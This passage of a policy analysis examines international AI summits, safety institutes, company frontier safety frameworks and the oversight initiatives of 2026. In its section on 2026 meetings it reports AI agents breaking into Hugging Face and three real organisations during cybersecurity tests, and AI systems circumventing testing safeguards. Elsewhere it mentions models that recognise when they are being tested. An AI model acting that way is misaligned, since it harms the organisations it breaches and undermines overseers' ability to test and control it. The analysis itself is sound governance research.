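The American institute gained wider access to AI models in 2026. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to examine their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

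The US institute's leadership has been less stable. The Associated Press reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

The centre has also become less open. The Associated Press found that it had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely particular systems performed. NIST does list guidance that the centre issued under its latest name on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The guidance covers how developers can prepare for accidents, but not what government testers found in particular models.

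Officials at the centre have also been asked to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The Information separately reported that three senior officials would move there to improve coordination, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear politicians will soften or suppress test results to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

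Both may turn out to be right. An institute inside the White House could warn the president quickly about a dangerous model while telling other countries less. That would hurt the network, whose members need to compare methods and results.

### The network's work under British coordination

The network agreed its new name and made Britain its coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. Officials emphasised public trust, which they said would help countries adopt AI and create jobs. A year earlier, the members had said they aimed to "advance AI safety".

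The network met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside another research conference. By then it had completed its first best-practice document, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI is the British institute. The document is for independent testers and covers four tasks:

- defining what a test is for and choosing suitable benchmarks
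- making results comparable, for example by using the same settings and scoring
- drawing out a model's full abilities, so that a poorly designed test does not make it look weaker than it is
- running tests, keeping logs and finding errors

This is useful because two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions if one gives it more time or better instructions. But the four tasks do not directly address a problem Bengio and colleagues identified, that models can recognise when they are being tested. A separate paper by Singapore's institute comes closer to addressing it by discussing how to build realistic test environments.

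Work on dangerous abilities has also continued. Canada's institute argued that testers should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. France's institute advised testers with limited resources to start from the decision their results will inform. The network plans to work next on AI agents, a subject ministers in Seoul had wanted to understand better.

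The United States still belongs to the network, whose members wrote the guidance partly to complement a NIST publication. The Trump administration evidently finds shared testing methods more acceptable than an international review of risks.

### Independence from the host, and reliance on Britain

The Safety Report and the institute network survived largely because summit hosts did not control their staff or money. France and India could leave the report out of a declaration, but they could not dismiss its writers or close its secretariat. The institutes answer to their own governments and have met at research conferences, so they did not need a summit host's invitation to meet.

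The two projects also require little of governments, which may have mattered as much. Neither the Safety Report nor the network's guidance is binding on governments or companies. A government that dislikes the findings can ignore them, which is easier than campaigning to end the work.

National politics harmed both the Safety Report and the institute network, even though neither depended on the summit hosts. The most damaging changes came from the United States, which has never hosted a summit. The Trump administration withdrew its support from the Safety Report and changed the purpose of the American institute. A sympathetic host in Paris or New Delhi might have given the projects more attention, but could not have prevented either decision.

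The network lost its connection to leaders' decisions when they stopped giving it prominence. In Seoul, the leaders supported the network while their ministers promised to work on risk thresholds. The network now helps testers measure models consistently, but governments have not asked it at any summit how dangerous a result would have to be before they acted. Velasco and colleagues had recommended regular contact between the summits and the network so that leaders could use its technical knowledge, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text provided for this.

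Britain has become more important to both the Safety Report and the safety institute network. One British institute houses most of the report's secretariat and coordinates the network, and its budget is much larger than its American counterpart's. If a future British government cut the institute's funding, both projects would suffer. The other participants could reduce this risk by sharing the costs or by agreeing on an international home for the report, which Britain has been waiting for since at least January 2025.

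## What became of the company safety commitments and the promised risk thresholds

Unlike the Safety Report and the institute network, the promises that companies made in Seoul had no staff or money to carry them from one summit to the next. The text the companies signed also didn't make anyone responsible for checking whether they kept those promises.

### What the companies signed

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online collection of AI policies, has eight numbered points and a deadline. For their frontier models, the companies promised to:

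1. Assess the risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards, and explain how they chose them.
3. Describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below it, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
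5. Assign people and resources to this work, and tell the public how it is going.
6. Publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit.

The fourth promise is the most demanding because it could force a company to give up a product. But each company set its own thresholds, though it was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and to follow any relevant international agreements that government had joined. The commitments also covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company that had fallen behind could argue that they did not apply to it. Because the science was still developing, companies could change their approach if they published their reasons.

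One of the sixteen companies was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. No Chinese company had joined the testing plan at Bletchley, so its participation was a gain for the Seoul summit.

Four more companies joined over the following months, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Comparing METR's lists with the original sixteen signatories suggests that the new ones were the American companies Magic and NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. That makes 20 signatories, 11 of them American. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

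### Who met the Paris deadline

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−. Even the stronger frameworks had vague thresholds.

Meta and xAI had at least published something, though xAI's framework was still a draft. METR named both in an entry dated 8 February, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42 (an Emirati company), Microsoft and OpenAI. METR did not present the list as complete and may have edited the entry later, so the exact number of companies that were on time is uncertain.

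The six companies that received an F are probably those that published nothing suitable. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four of the original signatories had no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM summarised the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

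Mistral, a French company, missed the deadline set for the Paris summit. The summit's statement did not say which companies had kept their promises. France was promoting its own AI industry and had little reason to name the companies that had not, though there is no evidence that it was protecting Mistral.

A fixed deadline in front of world leaders is the most likely reason that so many companies published safety policies within a few months. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies' policies, and by its March 2025 edition, twelve companies had published one. Some of them might have done so anyway, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had started before any deadline. But the others included Naver, Cohere and G42, which faced much less public pressure over catastrophic risk.

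The number stopped growing after the summit. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, and the same four original signatories were still missing, as were 01.AI and MiniMax.

### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scored the twelve published frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider".

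The table gives their overall scores next to METR's simpler check of whether each framework contains a particular element. Both assess the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
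| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories had published a policy with thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development, the core of what they promised in Seoul.

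The scores need careful interpretation. Low marks were likely because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that industries took decades to reach. They scored only what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less in private. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%, which is a better sign of what was possible.

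The thresholds were a particular weakness. In Seoul, the companies had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological weapons if it can give a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This describes the danger clearly, but two testers could easily disagree about what counts as meaningful.

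No company scored more than 50% on its commitment to stop. Meta promised to stop developing a model only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not meet that condition. xAI said it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Companies were least prepared for loss of control, one of the two risks Britain had chosen for the first summit. The median score for safeguards against it was 6%. Most frameworks described research the company hoped to do instead of measures it would take. This may be honest, since nobody yet has a reliable solution.

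xAI's record also shows why someone needs to check what companies do as well as what they write. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above them. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out.

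### How companies weakened their promises

xAI made other changes in the same revision. In the draft it had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. In the final version it dropped the first promise and wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement.

Google DeepMind also loosened its framework in 2025. One threshold had covered, for example, a model that could double the pace of AI progress seen between 2020 and 2024. The new version replaced this with a vaguer comparison with "historical rates" and let the company consider competitors' behaviour when deciding whether a risk was acceptable. But it covered more dangers, including manipulation and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

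Anthropic's revision was the most important because its framework had scored highest. The previous version committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Whether Anthropic would consider a pause now depended partly on what its competitors were doing.

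Anthropic explained its decision at length. Stelling and colleagues contrasted this with the revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind, which came without a clear justification. Anthropic wrote in the new policy's introduction that the risks to society "depend on the actions of many developers". This is a serious argument, because if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the rivals may build the dangerous system anyway, and the careful company will have less influence over how the technology develops. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage.

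Any company can measure its risk against its competitors, and if they all do, each has a reason to lower its standards whenever another does. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach because of "the evolving state of the science", but it contains no exception for competition. Anthropic met the requirement to give reasons, but it is hard to see how the new policy fits its promise not to develop a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

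The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally. One of its seven outside reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Mistral received an F and Z.ai a D−, since neither had published a framework two years after signing.

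The reviewers were not a neutral sample. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. But the changes to the frameworks are on record, and Stelling and colleagues had documented some of them using a different method.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalised companies that release open models, because customers decide how to deploy those models and which safety controls to add. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published a framework. Mistral was already developing open models when it signed the Seoul commitments, and Meta, which had also released open models, published one.

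### What the hosts could have asked

Anthropic's rewrite took effect three days after the New Delhi summit ended and five days after the company signed new promises there on usage data and multilingual testing. The timing is probably a coincidence. Ministers were not due to meet again for sixteen months.

A summit was a good place to deal with the competition problem, because a company that fears its rivals will carry on needs to know what they have promised and whether they are keeping to it. The signatories had all made the same promise on the same day in Seoul. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi could have asked each of them to present its thresholds, explain any changes since the last summit and say when it would complete any unfinished work. This would have needed a few officials and a public table, and METR had already done much of the work.

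Several private groups checked the companies, and their results did not always agree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because its written commitments were more explicit. The tracker AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at a wider range of safety work. Both approaches are reasonable, but a company with a bad score from one group can point to a better one elsewhere. Companies would find it harder to dismiss a method that 20 of them and their governments had accepted in advance.

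The hosts were only partly to blame for what followed. No host could have forced Anthropic to keep its promise, and regular questions from ministers would not have removed the commercial pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they support having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, do the same under terms that others can verify. The hosts missed a chance to start working out such terms soon after the companies made their promises.

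### From voluntary promises to law

Some governments have turned parts of the Seoul commitments into legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

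California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute also lists New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law among the state rules that are in force or due to take effect. The institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

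These laws set enforceable deadlines, which the summits did not. But companies still write most of the content. Under the California law, a company that makes a precise promise is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation. The fines are tiny relative to the companies' size. The laws also apply only in particular places, whereas the Seoul commitments included companies from China, South Korea and the Gulf.

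### The thresholds that governments promised

Ministers at the Seoul summit had hoped to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Companies had agreed to align their own thresholds with relevant international agreements, and a shared government threshold would have given them something to align with. It would also have dealt with an odd feature of the commitments, which let each company decide how much danger the rest of the world should accept, with advice from one government at most.

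The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) includes France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates in its list of countries. These are all the governments that have hosted or agreed to host a summit since, so the later hosts can't claim that they inherited a project they had no part in.

Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a threshold, a proposal for one or a new date for the work. The governments that had promised thresholds did not report on the promise in either text or say that they had given it up, although India's technology minister had drawn attention to thresholds in his foreword to the Safety Report. Officials may have discussed the subject in private, and the safety institutes' work on testing would help anyone who returned to it.

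Governments had set themselves a hard task in promising risk thresholds. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, even the best existing practices scored only 39% on analysing risk and setting thresholds, the lowest of any area, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. Governments would also have had to agree on how many deaths or how much damage makes a risk intolerable, and few of them want to publish such a figure. Nine months was probably too short for an agreement, but it was long enough for a progress report or a list of disagreements, and either would have given India something to continue.

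Governments have still had to make these decisions one at a time. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of its public release. The department cited national security and used export-control powers. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Other governments had no agreed threshold for judging whether the order was justified or whether they should have acted themselves.

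## Frontier-risk meetings held outside the series in 2026

After the dispute over Anthropic's model in June, further incidents were harder to treat as one company's problem. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The developers contained these incidents, but leaders who had heard the danger dismissed as science fiction in Paris now had real examples. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, and 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's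 technology envoy.

The incidents were not the only reason for these meetings. G7 leaders had already discussed regulation, security and access to advanced systems in Évian, France, in June, according to dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). The UN had planned its July meeting long before any agent reached Hugging Face.

### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

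The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July and was due to last two days. The UN convened it and invited companies, academics and civil society groups as well as governments. The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador were the co-chairs. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) quotes the Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, calling the Dialogue the first UN platform for discussing AI governance.

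Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. The figure is more plausible as a count of countries outside older, smaller bodies such as the OECD and the G7 than as a count of newcomers to the summit series. The UN has 193 members, and 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, so fewer than 111 could have been new to the series.

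The dialogue was mainly about subjects other than frontier risk. Before it opened, its co-chairs talked about public services, propaganda and developing countries' fear of falling too far behind to catch up. The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, told the meeting that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

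The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a report just before the dialogue, raised the subject of catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Britain chose those two risks as the themes for Bletchley. Ressa was more worried about lies spreading online, so the panel has the same disagreement over priorities as the summits, but it can cover both subjects without having to put a host's preferred one first.

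### The Norwegian and Finnish call

On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a one-page appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and its first signatories. They cited recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and then made three requests:

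1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

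The third request revived a subject that governments had left alone since Seoul, where ministers promised to work on risk thresholds. The new signatories did not say what the thresholds should be. They also created no agency or compulsory testing regime, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, so governments would have to negotiate all of that.

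Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison conveys the proposal's ambition, but nuclear inspectors can measure and account for uranium, while AI testers are still working out how to get comparable results from the same model.

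The first list has 22 names but covers only 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that Gill was counting 32 states and the Commission by late November.

The United States, China, Britain and France were all missing at the start. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Trump told the General Assembly his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing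 laws, including those against hacking, with heavy fines or prison for executives (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Governments could enforce those laws while negotiating a global agreement, but Spielkamp was right that enforcement doesn't need to wait for a new institution.

Norway has followed up most actively. It will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November its digital minister also agreed with his British counterpart to share methods for testing advanced systems and to look for ways to connect the two countries' international initiatives. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits them only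 to "explore" this.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Four days after the Norwegian and Finnish call, the American government announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the dialogue. The two sides were due to talk again by November.

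Only two governments take part, and most leading developers are based in their countries. That could make the channel more useful in an emergency than any declaration, since each government could warn the other about a runaway agent before the damage spread. The channel offers no direct help to a third country whose banks or hospitals are under attack. It also depends on what companies tell their own governments, and how quickly.

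### Macron's Paris Call

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, many by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Bengio also took part. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) draws on an account by the Élysée, which presented the meeting as a continuation of contacts made at the G7 in Évian.

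The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. The statement from the summit Macron presided over in February 2025 had mentioned none of these dangers.

The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to let qualified outsiders test their systems, and to have a way of shutting those systems down. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The safety institutes' network has a role in the evaluation work, which again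 links it to leaders' decisions.

The Élysée's claim that the declaration was the first to bring together AI companies' commitments for a coordinated international response is hard to accept, given the Frontier AI Safety Commitments signed in Seoul. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed in 2026. Five of them (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had also signed in Seoul, and the other five were Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Mistral was therefore making new promises while its Seoul one was still unmet.

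Fifteen of the 20 Seoul signatories were missing from the Paris Call, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers. The Call also seems less demanding of developers in one respect. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, while the Élysée's summary covers switching off a system that already exists.

Accounts also differ on which governments signed that day. The Canadian prime minister's office and dpa both named six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* includes Japan among the first endorsers, probably by mistake. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*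 (2026). Britain and Sierra Leone also attended without signing that day.

The number of signatories then grew quickly. Gill said before the Bridgetown summit that 17 states and ten developers had signed, while Macron said at the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had. Both counts could be correct, because a state can have two signatories, as Finland did in September, and another signatory may have joined between the two statements.

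Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French account. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". Macron has since argued, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A large market such as the EU could make the threat of exclusion credible, though the French government can't impose that condition there alone.

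Yet the Élysée's list for the meeting included no EU representative, as dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reported. The article asked whether Macron was bypassing the Union, which has the most developed binding rules on these models. EU leaders held their own discussion in Dublin that month, during Ireland's presidency of the Council. A common position there would matter more than in most of the other forums, because the EU can already fine developers.

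Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20 when the country chairs it in 2027.

### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November, alongside the second meeting of the UN scientific panel. Gill expected about 150 participants, in person and online, but the UN's advance information put the number at more than 250, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Those expected included ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers left military AI off the programme.

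Most of the countries these governments had in mind will never build a frontier model. According to a World Bank report Gill cited, high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six. An early warning about an AI-driven cyberattack is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. Mottley said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also said her government needed an off-switch for the systems it bought, and she wanted this to be a condition of purchase. A country can put that condition in a contract without waiting for a treaty, but Barbados is a small customer and might need its neighbours to make the same demand.

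Although this was a safety summit, access took up a good part of it. One roundtable covered inclusion and linguistic diversity. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host the summit series in 2028, spoke about languages, heritage and her country's Arabic models in a session called "AI for Humanity" (WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026)). The scientific panel published a brief the day before, advising that countries could adapt open models or build narrower systems instead of relying on frontier ones. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported the panel's view that countries could "therefore sidestep many AI risks". The advice is sensible for systems a country runs itself, but it doesn't protect the country from an agent that escapes from someone else's test.

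The organisers did not plan a negotiated text. At the end, the two hosts called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, but accounts differ on what Guterres asked governments to do. dpa-AFX quoted him asking them to "begin discussions", while Berliner Zeitung and Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, citing AFP, reported that he wanted them to draw up the framework within a year. Guterres's term ends in December, and he said he would urge his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI.

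Guterres also repeated his New Delhi proposal for a $3 billion fund, but the hosts' text named no donors.

### Who signed, compared with Bletchley and New Delhi

Readers can compare the calls launched in September and November with the summit declarations using Computer Weekly's list of the Bletchley signatories and the official New Delhi list.

| Text | States at launch | Later count | Bletchley countries included | United States and China | Company signatories |
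|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 29 | All 28 | Both | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 86 | 90 | 26 | Both | None |
| Norwegian and Finnish call, 2026 | 20 | 32 | 10 of the first 20 | Neither at launch | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 | 17 or 18 | 3 of the first 6 | Neither at launch | 10, later 11 |

Ten of the first 20 states in the Norwegian and Finnish call were at Bletchley, and another four (Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Latvia) were represented there through the EU. The other six, Norway, Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa, were not represented there. The first list included the United Arab Emirates but none of the four governments that had hosted a summit, nor Switzerland, the next host.

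The Paris Call began with an even narrower group. Five of its first six governments had already signed in September, and the sixth was France. Macron added the companies on the day.

Bletchley was unusual because the United States and China both supported a text on frontier risk. This was not true of either call. Both countries supported the New Delhi declaration, but it contained nothing on frontier risk. The two governments now discuss frontier risk with each other, while most of the countries that want an international institution discuss it elsewhere.

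### Did the hosts drop the subject, or did it find other homes?

The hosts arguably dropped frontier-risk work from the summits. In February 2025 the columnist Parmy Olson complained that the Paris statement put economic opportunity ahead of the measures begun in Britain and South Korea. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson called for compulsory tests before release and capability thresholds that would trigger further audits. In September 2026, 20 governments asked for compulsory tests before release and for meetings when models crossed capability thresholds. Some governments evidently still wanted this work, which the summits had stopped doing.

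But the governments involved had let that happen. Of the ten Bletchley countries on the first Norwegian and Finnish list, nine had endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months before. Perhaps they thought frontier risk could wait, or wasn't worth a quarrel with India. The summer's incidents made it look more urgent. Even if India had kept it on the programme in February, the text might still have been weak.

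The other possibility is that the forums now serve different purposes, with the summit series helping countries use AI, the UN giving every government a voice, small groups writing demands for developers, and Washington and Beijing handling emergencies. Some of this division is deliberate. The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel, and the signatories of the Paris Call chose to build on the institute network instead of starting another.

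The timing makes it less likely that frontier risk left the summits because it had moved to a better-suited forum. The Paris signatories did not refer it to one in 2025, and the new calls came only after the incidents.

The forums also overlap. Suppose an agent developed in California attacks a port in Kenya. Kenya's president signed a call for governments to share reports of serious incidents, the signatories of the Paris Call have promised better early warnings, the United States and China have their own channel, and Guterres wants cross-border reporting in his framework, but nobody has decided who should tell Kenya. In May, Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* had described international AI governance as a "confounding patchwork" of efforts that were too narrow, too exclusive or impossible to enforce, and the autumn's meetings added several more efforts.

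The hosts' choices better explain how the gap opened, while the separate forums show roughly how governments have begun to fill it. Like the summits, these forums are fragile because they depend on who leads them. Guterres leaves office in December 2026, Macron's term ends in May 2027, and Norway chairs the Nordic and Baltic group for a single year.

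## How much of the shift was the host's doing

The hosts' choices opened the gap that the 2026 meetings began to fill, but other things changed in the same period. The United States elected a new government, three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as had endorsed Bletchley's, and governments began competing for data centres. Each of these changes could have moved the agenda regardless of who hosted. Separating their effects from the hosts' influence requires first establishing how far the agenda moved, and when.

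### Counting "safety" and "risk"

The declarations differ in length, so a fair comparison uses the number of times a word appears per 1,000 words. The Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" 18 times in 1,135 words, counting "risks" and "risk-based", which is 15.9 per 1,000 words.

The table gives the same calculation for each summit's main declaration. It uses the UK government's copy of the Bletchley text, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris statement, and the New Delhi text from the Embassy of India in Belgrade. The counts leave out titles, signatories and notes. They combine "safe" and "safety" but exclude "safeguards".

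| Declaration | Words | "Safe" or "safety" | Per 1,000 | "Risk" | Per 1,000 | "Catastrophic" | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 15 | 13.2 | 18 | 15.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Seoul (leaders), 2024 | 682 | 12 | 17.6 | 4 | 5.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 6 | 7.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | about 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rate for "risk" fell at every summit after the first. The largest drop, almost two-thirds, came at Seoul, when Britain was still co-host and Joe Biden was still the American president.

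Leaders in Seoul did use "safety" more often than governments had at Bletchley, but mostly as a label. Five of the 12 uses are in the summit's slogan of safety, innovation and inclusivity, and another four are in proper names, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the title of a UN resolution. Similarly, two of the six uses in Paris are in lists of good qualities that AI should have, and two refer to the earlier summits. "Risk" is therefore the better guide to whether governments were discussing harm. The only risk the Paris signatories mentioned was to "information integrity".

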